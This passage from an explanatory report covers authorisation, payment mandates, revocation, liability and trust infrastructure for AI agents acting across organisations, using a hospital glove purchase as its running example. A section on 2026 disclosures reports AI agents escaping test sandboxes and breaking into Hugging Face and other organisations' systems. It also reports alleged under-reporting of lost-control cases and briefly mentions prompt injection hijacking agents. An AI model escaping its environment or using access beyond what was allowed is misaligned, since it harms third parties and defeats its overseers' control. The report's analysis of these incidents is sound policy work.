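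The second step is less clear. Suppose the procurement company offers its service as an MCP tool, and that tool has to ask the bank for a payment. MCP sensibly forbids the tool from forwarding the purchasing agent's token, which was meant for the procurement company alone. But tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) notes that the protocol leaves developers to work out how the tool gets permission for its own calls. Token exchange is the obvious answer, and developers have asked for explicit support for it.

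The Model Context Protocol (MCP) works better when one company controls the logins. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), another IETF draft, describes how an employer's login system can vouch for an employee's agent to a different application. According to MCP's developer guide, if the employer's system refuses, it issues no grant, so the agent has nothing to present. The hospital could use this to decide centrally which outside services its agents may reach.

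Otsuka and colleagues find that A2A helps agents discover each other and protects their descriptions with signatures, but leaves all decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols. Two companies whose agents both use A2A can therefore exchange tasks without having agreed on any permissions.

### Asking a person about one payment

A bank may want a person's approval for a large payment, even when the agent's token allows the payment. If the agent asks the person and reports the answer, the bank can't tell what question the person saw. DeCock describes an early draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, that lets the bank write the question.

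When an agent requests a payment of €8,400, the bank replies with a signed description of that payment. The agent passes the description to an authorisation server, which finds the right person to approve it. If the agent changes the description, the signature becomes invalid. If the person agrees, the server issues a token for that payment only, and the bank checks that the token matches its description. Consent fatigue remains a risk if the bank asks for approval too often.

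### Signed payment mandates

Permission to pay is more developed than other kinds of permission, perhaps because shops and banks already put so much effort into disputes over who authorised what. A payment mandate is a signed record of what a customer allowed an agent to buy.

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. If the customer is present, the shop signs a cart with the items and the price, and the customer approves it with a key on their own device, which creates a cart mandate. If the customer will be away, they first sign an intent mandate that describes what they want and sets conditions such as the permitted shops and an expiry date. The card network and the customer's bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

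Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the customer's card number with a substitute that only a particular agent can use, within limits. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds signed messages that let a shop recognise an approved agent.

| | AP2 | Card networks' schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the permission | A signed description of the cart or the conditions | A substitute card number tied to an agent |
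| Who can stop a bad payment | Any participant that checks the mandate | The network or the bank that issued the card |
| Payment methods | Cards first, with others planned | The network's own cards |
| Role in a dispute | Evidence of what the customer signed | Evidence of which agent paid, under the network's existing dispute rules |

AP2 gives better evidence of what the customer wanted, but the card networks can better enforce a limit. Every payment on the card passes through them, so they can also keep a running total for that card. The approaches can be used together, and Mastercard has worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a signed record that links a customer's instructions to the resulting purchase. All these schemes were designed mainly for shoppers. A hospital that pays invoices by bank transfer would gain little from a substitute card number, but its bank could use a signed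 mandate too.

A mandate is more useful as evidence in some disputes than in others. If the hospital denies ordering 840 boxes of gloves, the cart mandate shows that somebody used the buyer's key to approve that quantity at €8,400. It doesn't show that the buyer read the screen, or rule out that a thief unlocked the device. If the distributor charges €9,400 instead, its signature on the cart is strong evidence against it. If the gloves never arrive, the mandate doesn't help, and the hospital needs the delivery record.

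An intent mandate is weaker evidence because the buyer never saw the cart. It can show that the purchase met the conditions the buyer signed, but those conditions may be open to interpretation. If the mandate asked for "good-quality examination gloves" and the agent bought the cheapest ones, both sides can argue that the wording supports them. A later section covers who then bears the loss.

### Taking permission back

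On Thursday morning, the finance director learns that the storeroom is full and cancels the €20,000 authority. Whether this stops the purchase depends on how the other organisations check tokens.

Many services verify a token by its signature and expiry time alone. That is fast and works even if the issuer's server is down, but a cancelled or stolen token stays usable until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) reports that members had seen agents in production using tokens that lasted four months. A thief who steals such a token at a random moment can use it for two months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. The foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes.

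Short token lifetimes help less if each step in the chain issues a token with a new full lifetime. Suppose each of three steps issues a ten-minute token, and the director cancels just after the first is issued. An agent could exchange that token for a second just before it expires, exchange the second for a third in the same way, and still make a payment almost 30 minutes after the cancellation. If no token may outlast the one it came from, any payment must come within ten minutes of the cancellation. Unfortunately, Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow exceptions to this rule.

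Cancelling the first token doesn't automatically cancel the others. Jones and colleagues state that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, and leave it to each system to pass on cancellations. The Coalition for Secure AI wants the end of one delegation to end all those below it. Across organisations, this requires each server to keep a record of where it sent authority and each recipient to act on cancellation notices.

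The alternative is to ask the issuer about every request. A cancellation then takes effect at once, but the issuer's service must always be available. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If a purchase requires live checks with four such services that fail independently, then for about 35 hours a year at least one of them will be down. During those hours, the hospital must either stop purchases or accept tokens it can't check.

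Warning messages offer a compromise. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, lets one organisation tell another immediately that it has ended a session or changed a credential. Services don't have to ask about every request, but if a message is lost, the token keeps working, so it still needs to expire soon. According to DeCock, a stricter version of CAEP, meant to make different products work together, went to a members' vote in autumn 2026.

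The choice should depend on the action. A token for reading a price list can stay valid for ten minutes without a check, because a thief could do little harm with it. Before making a payment, the bank should check online that the token is still valid. It has to be online to move the money anyway, so the extra check adds little burden.

Long jobs make this harder, because an agent that spends three days negotiating needs to renew its permission without asking the buyer each time. OAuth does this with a refresh token, which the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 version of MCP clarifies how agents' software can request refresh tokens for such work. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against issuing them across organisations, because an agent could keep getting new tokens from the distributor after the hospital had ended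 its session. Making the agent return to the hospital's server for each new grant is safer, since the hospital can refuse.

### When a valid permission buys the wrong gloves

A purchase can be wrong even when every permission check passes. Suppose the finance director's authority is genuine, each agent narrows it correctly, the running total is right and nobody has cancelled anything. The bank could still pay an approved supplier €8,400 for 840 boxes of extra-small gloves when nearly all the surgeons need medium or large.

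The payment was permitted because the authority covered gloves. The director meant gloves the hospital could use, but didn't think to say so. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that checking whether a person or account had authorisation is no longer enough, and that every significant step must stay within the principal's mandate. Even that requirement may not be enough here, because the extra-small gloves fall within the mandate as written.

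Otsuka and colleagues list five critical gaps that no current technology or regulation resolves, and one of them is checking an agent's intent. Like the hospital's other fixed limits, a token only covers conditions that somebody thought of in advance, and strict conditions also block good purchases. If the director specified medium gloves and they sold out, a sensible buyer might accept a mix of small and large for a week, but an agent with a strict token couldn't.

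South and colleagues suggest translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. This would help if the director saw the rules before signing, since a screen that lists "gloves, any size" might prompt a correction. But the translation can introduce errors. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) treats clear intent as part of delegation, along with the transfer of authority and responsibility. That seems right for people too, since a new employee given the same instruction might also have bought the wrong size.

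In some designs, a token includes the purpose of the request. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a field that labels the agent's intent as processing an invoice. The field is useful only if the hospital's purchasing system, rather than the agent, fills it in from the original order.

It can also be unclear whose intent counts. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent that serves a shared chat channel with twelve members, each with different permissions. If the agent may do only what all twelve may do, one junior member can leave it almost powerless. If it may do whatever any of them may do, a ward clerk can use it to spend the finance director's budget. OAuth was designed for one person authorising one program and does not resolve this. Until there is a solution, the hospital should have the agent act for one named person at a time, using only that person's permissions.

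Evidence from outside the chain can reveal some of the remaining mistakes. The hospital's stock system records which sizes the wards use, so it could flag an order for 840 extra-small boxes before the bank pays. This check works because it uses information about the hospital's needs that neither the token nor the bank holds.

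## What happens when agents of several organisations cause a loss?

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent orders 600 boxes of gloves for €6,000 on Monday. The distributor accepts the order, but a network fault stops its confirmation from reaching the hospital. The agent treats the order as failed and sends it again five minutes later under a new order number. The distributor processes this as a second order, delivers 600 boxes on Tuesday and another 600 on Wednesday, and receives €6,000 for each delivery. Each payment matches an order, an invoice and a delivery, and is within the hospital's limits, so the payment check allows both.

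### From detection to repayment

On Monday, a distributor receives two identical orders for gloves from a hospital, five minutes apart. The distributor could have spotted the problem then, but on Thursday a storeroom worker has nowhere to put the gloves. The hospital's log shows one failed order and one successful one, while the distributor's shows two successful orders, so they have to compare records to find the fault.

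The hospital can suspend its agent at once. If the agent has sent other duplicates, the hospital also needs the distributor to hold those shipments and the bank to refuse the payments, because tokens issued earlier may still work. The distributor then agrees to take back 600 unopened boxes and refund €6,000, minus a €480 restocking fee. Sending them back costs €120, so there is a loss of €600 that somebody has to bear.

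| Step | What the hospital can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare orders with stock | The distributor's record of both orders |
| Stopping | Suspend its agent | The distributor holds shipments and the bank holds payments |
| Reversal | Pack up the gloves | The distributor accepts them and refunds the money |
| Paying the loss | Absorb the €600 | An agreement or a court ruling on who owes it |

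None of this would have happened if the agent had reused the original order number whenever it retried and the distributor had ignored any number it had already accepted. This convention is simple, but it only works if both organisations follow it.

### Undoing an agent's actions

Chan and colleagues use the term "rollback" for voiding or undoing an agent's action. A rollback system needs ways to reverse the action and for people to request the reversal. Banks can already void some fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts, but agents may create far more requests in settings without a rollback system. Rollbacks could also limit the spread of an attack. If a malicious message is hijacking one agent after another, whoever runs the message channel could withdraw the message before more agents read it.

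Sellers have reasons to resist rollbacks. A distributor can't plan its stock if customers cancel orders at unpredictable rates. Free cancellation would also give the hospital less reason to check its agent, since the distributor would pay for the hospital's carelessness. Chan and colleagues suggest that users pay a premium or part of the cost for access to rollbacks. The €480 restocking fee has a similar effect.

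Some actions are beyond the reach of any rollback.

| Can anyone repair the harm? | Examples | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by reversing the action | An unshipped order; a payment the bank is still holding | Let the agent act, then check promptly |
| Only with money | Return carriage; a payment that a thief has spent | Cap the amount and agree in advance who pays |
| No | A patient's death; a diagnosis sent to a stranger | Remove the agent's access or require a person's approval |

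Courts award money for deaths and breaches of privacy, but money doesn't bring back the patient or make the diagnosis secret again. Actions can also become harder to repair over time. Cancelling the second glove order would have cost nothing on Monday, but by Thursday it cost €600. If the distributor had gone bankrupt over the weekend, the hospital might have recovered very little.

### Holding a payment before it is final

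Staged settlement keeps a payment reversible for longer. The bank reserves the money and releases it only after a set period or once a condition is met. In escrow, a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. Escrow wouldn't have caught the duplicate order, because both deliveries arrived. A 24-hour hold could have caught it if a person or program had compared the payment with the week's other orders during the hold.

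Chan and colleagues describe a more ambitious condition, in which two parties agree to reverse a transaction if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Software can apply this condition automatically, but Gong points out that contract code alone can't determine whether a malicious web page misled an agent. The parties still need a monitor they both trust.

The direct cost of waiting is small. At 5% interest a year, holding €6,000 for a day costs the distributor about €0.82. If catching a duplicate saved €600, the hold would pay for itself by catching one duplicate in about every 730 payments. The delay matters more if the distributor won't ship until it has the money and a ward is running out of gloves. If three organisations in a chain each hold the payment for a day, the distributor waits three days. The hospital could therefore hold only payments that resemble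 recent ones or go to new suppliers, and release the rest immediately.

Payment systems are mostly getting faster. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments, which arrive within ten seconds. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A duplicate order isn't fraud, so a hospital that wants a hold should set up its own before its instruction reaches the bank.

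### Reporting incidents

All these remedies depend on the right people learning about the problem. The developer of the hospital's agent may see that the agent sent a message, but not how the message affected the distributor's agent. Chan and colleagues therefore propose incident reporting systems that accept reports from agents as well as people. These systems would need to collect evidence, filter out worthless reports and pass the rest to someone who can respond. They would be especially useful for agents that run on a user's own computer, where no company monitors them.

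An attacker could also flood such a system with convincing false reports to distract investigators from a real theft. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would help, but companies may then keep quiet for fear of damaging their reputation. Aviation reduces that fear by keeping reports confidential. Confidentiality helps an industry learn from mistakes, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs to know right away whether somebody's agent has copied its patient records.

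### The 2026 disclosures

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after leaving their hacking test environment. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source on 21 July. A week later, it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident and that it was notifying service owners.

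*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in the earliest cases in April. In one case they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and sent notifications on 27 July. When it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

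Hugging Face knew about an attack but not who was behind it. Anthropic knew about intrusions that the victims had missed, and at least one victim was not warned for nearly three months or longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model during its own testing.

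There were probably many more incidents than the public knew about. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, but made only 27 public. The 80 cases are losses of control, not successful attacks. The state also alleges that in September OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours until people stepped in. No court has tested these claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

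### The European Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about the incidents before going public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August and requested information from the leading developers. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had happened in Europe and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

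Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

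The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act doesn't apply during testing but does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it wouldn't by itself require developers to secure the test beforehand. Bloomberg's unnamed sources suggest a broader argument, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

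### Is there a duty to tell those affected?

Most reporting duties require a company to tell an authority rather than the organisation its agent has harmed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's law didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, because the law covers only much more serious harm and excludes this type of test.

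Data protection law comes closer to protecting individuals. Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These duties fall on the organisation responsible for the data, so if an outside agent copies a hospital's records, the hospital must notify its patients. But a hospital that never notices the breach, like the two organisations Anthropic reached, will not report it.

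The law should probably require whoever runs an agent to warn an organisation promptly after discovering that the agent entered its systems or caused it a loss. Until it does, organisations can write this duty into their contracts, with a deadline and a contact who answers at night. Suppose a faulty agent creates ten duplicate orders a day, each costing €600 to reverse. If the distributor waits three days to report them, the delay costs €18,000. A contract can't help when the agent comes from a company the hospital has never dealt with, as in the summer's incidents.

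### Who pays for the extra gloves?

The hospital can't easily disown the second order. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. Courts elsewhere have reached similar results under ordinary contract law. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange where a fault had led programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The court held that the trades were binding and that Quoine, by reversing them the next day, had broken its contract with the trader who profited.

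The court asked what the programmer knew, because the programs followed fixed rules. That test is harder to apply to a language model, since nobody programmed the particular decision in advance. The distributor generally couldn't enforce the second glove order if it knew the order was a mistake. But two identical orders are weak evidence that it knew, because a hospital might want 1,200 boxes, so the hospital would probably have to rely on the distributor's returns policy. The hospital would be in a stronger position if the distributor had delivered once and the agent had paid the same invoice twice, because it could then demand the second payment back as money it never owed.

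The bank is unlikely to owe the €600 for the duplicate order, because the hospital had authorised its agent to pay. EU payment law requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise, normally by the end of the next business day. This protects the hospital if a thief steals the agent's key, although businesses can agree to weaker protection than consumers get. Prompt injection is a harder case, because the agent has authority to pay but follows a thief's instructions. British banks must repay most consumers up to £85,000 if they are tricked into sending a transfer, but a hospital is too large to qualify.

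The hospital could also try to recover the loss from the agent's developer, but software contracts often limit what the developer owes. The hospital couldn't use the EU's revised Product Liability Directive to recover the money it lost on the gloves, because only individuals can claim under it, for injury and for damage to private property or data. The directive covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, and it makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. A patient injured by a defective clinical agent could claim, and a court may presume the defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove.

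When an agent harms an outsider, the organisation using it can't usually blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness even if the employer was careful, but an agent is not an employee, so an injured outsider may have to prove that the organisation itself was careless in choosing, limiting or supervising the agent.

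### Do agents lack a liability framework?

Contract, negligence, payment and product law all apply when autonomous AI agents cause a loss, and Gong concludes that the legal person behind an agent remains responsible for what it does. But no comprehensive law assigns losses among an agent's developer, its user and the other organisations involved, and the European Commission dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025. Otsuka and colleagues argue that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. They are right that there is no comprehensive law, but the claim is misleading if it suggests that nobody is liable.

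Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A nonprofit relied on this rule when it sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case, and the rule doesn't divide the loss among several defendants.

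The main gap is how to divide the loss between the organisations. In the glove order, the hospital's agent retried after a fault and the distributor's agent accepted an order that looked valid, so neither organisation was obviously careless. They could agree in their supply contract who pays in such cases. For example, the hospital might pay for a duplicate that its agent sent under a new order number, and the distributor might pay for one that it accepted under an old number. Signed receipts would show which number was used.

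### What insurers cover

Insurance could cover losses that these rules don't shift to someone else, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to losses caused by agents. General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people and damage to their property, so it wouldn't cover the hospital's €600. Cyber insurance often pays only if there was an attack or a security failure, and the duplicate order involved neither.

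Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, covering almost any use of AI. A hospital should check each renewal, because a policy that covered its agent's mistakes last year may no longer do so.

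Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla introduced a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims that arise when an AI product performs worse than expected. Insurers and customers could dispute whether this covers an agent that always made mistakes at about the expected rate. Insurers also worry about receiving many claims at once. If one faulty model update cost 10,000 hospitals €6,000 each, the total would be €60 million, and an insurer that had priced the risks as independent could lack the money to pay the claims.

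## Who should build and run the shared infrastructure?

The hospital and the distributor can exchange keys, agree on what a permission means and settle in their contract who pays for a duplicate order. But the hospital has dozens of suppliers, and each supplier may have hundreds of customers, so arranging this separately for each pair soon becomes unmanageable. The organisations could instead use shared infrastructure, such as a directory of the organisations that run agents and the keys they use. Someone has to pay for the directory, run it and decide who may join, and organisations have to start using it before it is very useful.

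### Why nobody wants to go first

Suppose a scheme for agent IDs costs the hospital €20,000 a year and saves it €1,000 a year for each supplier that accepts the IDs. If all 40 suppliers accept them, the hospital gains €20,000 a year, but if only five do, it loses €15,000. It needs 20 suppliers to break even. The hospital therefore waits for enough suppliers to accept the IDs, while the suppliers wait for hospitals to join the scheme.

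Partial adoption also achieves less than the adoption rate suggests. If 10% of organisations use a common ID, and all organisations deal with each other at random, both sides can use it in only 1% of dealings. At 50% adoption, the figure is 25%.

Chan and colleagues expect infrastructure to spread more easily when its creators already have a network, as Google did when it launched A2A with many large companies. A small developer's protocol could lose to a worse one just because the developer lacks such a network.

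Spending checks and ways to cancel orders avoid this problem because they help the hospital from the first day. The hospital should therefore start with its own payment checks, logs and off-switch. It can then agree on IDs and signed receipts with the few suppliers that handle most of its orders, and join a wider scheme later. Chan and colleagues take no position on what to build first, but they suggest that organisations with few resources might favour infrastructure that works without wide adoption.

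Separate channels for agents' traffic may be an exception. A service could close its agent channel during an attack without locking out human users. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might soon use ordinary websites well enough to have little reason to switch to separate channels. Agents have improved a lot since then, so delay could make these channels harder to introduce.

### Four ways to run it

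With a central registry, one organisation would list everyone whose agents may take part. The distributor would look up the hospital there and find its current key.

In a federation, each sector has a body that vouches for its own members. A health authority might sign a statement containing the hospital's key, and a common authority might sign one containing the health authority's key. The distributor's software follows these signatures until it reaches an authority it already trusts, called a trust anchor.

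With decentralised credentials, the hospital chooses its issuers, holds their signed statements and presents them itself. No single body controls the system, but the distributor still has to decide which issuers to trust.

Finally, a large technology or payment company could vouch for agents that use its platform. The hospital and the distributor might both have accounts there already.

| | Trust | Cost | Privacy | Resilience | Small firms |
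|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central registry** | Simple to check, but everyone depends on one operator | Low per member if many join | The operator may see who deals with whom | One failure can affect everyone | Easy to find; entry depends on one set of rules |
| **Sector federation** | Each body vouches for members it knows | Sector bodies must agree on common rules | Each body sees less | Other sectors can continue if one fails | Easier if a sector body does the technical work |
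| **Decentralised credentials** | The recipient must judge many issuers | Cheap to issue, but expensive to judge | Can reveal only chosen facts | No central service has to be online | Open to all, but unknown issuers may be ignored |
| **Large platforms** | Rests on a company's reputation and contracts | Cheap to start; fees may rise | The platform may see orders and payments | Well-funded, but many users fail together | Quick to join, but the platform may favour its own agents |

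Platforms can start most easily because they already have customers, but they also have commercial reasons to limit what they build. Chan and colleagues note that an ID system might not recognise a competitor's IDs, much as a restaurant cannot take its Yelp reviews to Google. They add that a business funded by advertising might prefer a protocol that makes adverts hard for agents to block. Edwards (2026), who runs two companies in the field and so writes as a competitor, describes the competition between protocols as a land grab in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*.

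A dispute between Amazon and Meta shows what can happen without a shared system. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports that Amazon blocked purchases by Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because the agent did not identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include a short text in their web requests, but any program can copy that text, so it is poor evidence of identity. Amazon has a fair interest in knowing what is using its customers' accounts, but it also sells its own shopping tools and decides alone which rivals' agents may use its site.

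The OpenID Foundation favours a federation and offers its own specification, OpenID Federation, as one way to build it. It expects large organisations to run their own trust anchors and small ones to use somebody else's as a service. It argues that cable modems show such systems can grow. Manufacturers and operators issue certificates to the modems, which check that new software is signed before running it. This is better evidence that the technology can grow than that organisations will adopt it. A cable operator can refuse to connect a modem that lacks a certificate, but a distributor that refused every hospital without agent IDs would lose most of its customers.

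### Web certificates and DigiNotar

When someone opens their bank's website, a certificate authority has already vouched that the site's key belongs to that web address. The browser trusts a list of these authorities. For many years, any authority on the list could issue a certificate for almost any site, so the security of every site depended on the weakest authority.

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority on that list. In July 2011 an intruder used its systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and cancelled the false certificates it found, but did not warn the public. In late August a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Investigators later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably been exposed to interception.

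Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had used its certificates for public services and needed time to replace them, so Microsoft delayed the Dutch release of the update that blocked them. Removing a bad authority was necessary, but it also put the honest organisations that depended on that authority at risk.

Public logs were the main technical response. Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each certificate to logs that anyone can read, and the site's owner can watch for certificates it never requested. This makes a false certificate much harder to hide, though it doesn't prevent one from being issued. Chrome has required logging for new certificates since 2018. In 2015 the logs helped Google discover that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's addresses without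 permission. Browser makers later withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates in stages.

A federation for agents could use both lessons. The health authority should be able to vouch for hospitals but not banks, so that an intruder who stole its key could not impersonate a bank. The OpenID Foundation recommends such limits on issuers. Public logs could list the keys that hospitals use to certify their agents. They should not list every agent's credential, because competitors could then learn when a hospital starts a new project.

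Web certificates also became cheap. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, has issued them free since 2015, using software to check that an applicant controls a web address. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% that year to about 80% five years later, though browser warnings and search rankings also helped. Checking that an applicant is a licensed hospital costs more, because someone has to compare the applicant's details with official records.

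Rules for agents' credentials would be harder to enforce than rules for web certificates. A few browser makers could require public logs of certificates and remove an authority from almost everyone's computer. No similar group controls the programs that receive agents' orders, so thousands of distributors and banks would each have to update their own list of trusted authorities. An agent's permission to spend money can also change within an hour, whereas control of a web address, which a certificate confirms, is fairly stable.

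Certificates of good behaviour have a worse record. TRUSTe, later called TrustArc, certified websites' privacy practices. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that TRUSTe often made no checks and that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In 2014 the company settled US charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews. A directory for agents should therefore start with facts that others can check, such as a hospital's licence and its current key, before it adds claims that an agent is safe.

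### Open banking's directory

Open banking lets a customer give another firm access to their bank account without sharing a password. In 2017 Britain's competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to provide this access and to pay for a body to write common standards and run a directory.

The directory separates the decision to trust a firm from the technical check. The FCA first decides whether to authorise the firm. If it does, the firm enrols in the directory and gets certificates for its software. When that software contacts a bank, the bank checks the certificate and the firm's status, and asks the customer to approve access.

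Requiring the largest banks to take part in open banking solved the problem of who goes first, because firms knew those banks had to join. Growth still took years, from about one million users in Britain in early 2020, two years after launch, to about 15 million by mid-2025.

Small firms gained access to banks that might otherwise have ignored them, but connecting directly requires authorisation, which takes time and money. Many instead use the connection of a firm that is already authorised. This lowers the cost of entry but concentrates traffic in a few intermediaries.

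Political changes can also break a directory. When the Brexit transition ended in 2020, British firms lost the EU certificates that many banks used to recognise them, and the FCA had to allow substitutes. A hospital that buys from abroad should not depend on a single country's authority.

Open banking is a closer match for agents than web certificates are, because it combines a known firm, a limited permission and a customer's consent. But it covers two main activities, reading accounts and starting payments, and a financial regulator oversees both. The hospital's agent might order gloves, book an engineer and send patient records, and no single regulator oversees all three. The directory is also limited to identifying firms and their software, so a bank cannot use it to check whether a language model has misunderstood its task.

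For banks and hospitals, a federation seems the best of the four arrangements. Regulators and professional bodies already know which organisations hold licences, and limits on each body would contain a failure like DigiNotar's. Suppliers without a sector body, such as a stationery firm, could use a general company identifier. The credentials could use decentralised formats, which would let a hospital switch to another issuer. Platforms could compete to provide the software. Large public buyers could create early demand by requiring any agent ID scheme they use to accept IDs from several issuers.

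### Who is building what

Much of this work has begun, but a published document may be a finished standard, an early draft or one company's proposal. Flanagan (2026) warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the IETF's OAuth group can discuss a proposal without having accepted it.

| Organisation | Finished or in use | Draft or planned |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines for protecting tokens; ten design tenets | Laboratory demonstrations and a practice guide for agents |
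| IETF | General standards such as token exchange | Agent authentication; records of delegation between agents |
| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN; CAEP warning messages | A stricter common profile for company logins, IPSIE |
| W3C, which sets web standards | Decentralised identifiers; verifiable credentials | Protocols for agents on the web |
| Linux Foundation and its agent foundations | MCP, A2A and x402, which are open protocols in use | Further versions of each |

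NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, warning in the announcement of "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if agents could not work together reliably. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands of work: helping industry write voluntary standards, removing barriers to open protocols, and researching agents' identity and security. The National Science Foundation, a US research funder, supports the security of open-source projects, including agent protocols.

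In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens. Its project for agents is less advanced, and in November *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the laboratory demonstration as planned. According to Biometric Update, NIST has decided to include both consumers' and companies' agents in the project. But its original plan left out external agents from untrusted sources.

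At the IETF, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose combining existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. They work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, so the approach has powerful support. In the June minutes of the IETF (2026) group on software identity, a supporter of the work nevertheless said the draft felt like a shopping list of standards and left unclear how the pieces would fit together. In July, the IETF group still listed agent authentication as proposed new work. The idea of a group on audit records got a preliminary session at the November meeting, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

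Although many organisations are involved, Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication between those two bodies than expected. Even a finished standard may not make products compatible. ITmedia's *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか* explains that existing login standards have so many options that suppliers implement them differently. IPSIE is meant to fix this by specifying which features every business application should support.

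The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, has become the main home for open agent protocols. Google gave it A2A in June 2025, and Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay* reports that the Linux Foundation has also launched a foundation for x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Moving a protocol to a foundation makes it harder for its inventor to change the terms alone, but the large companies that pay for engineers may still have the most influence over the protocol.

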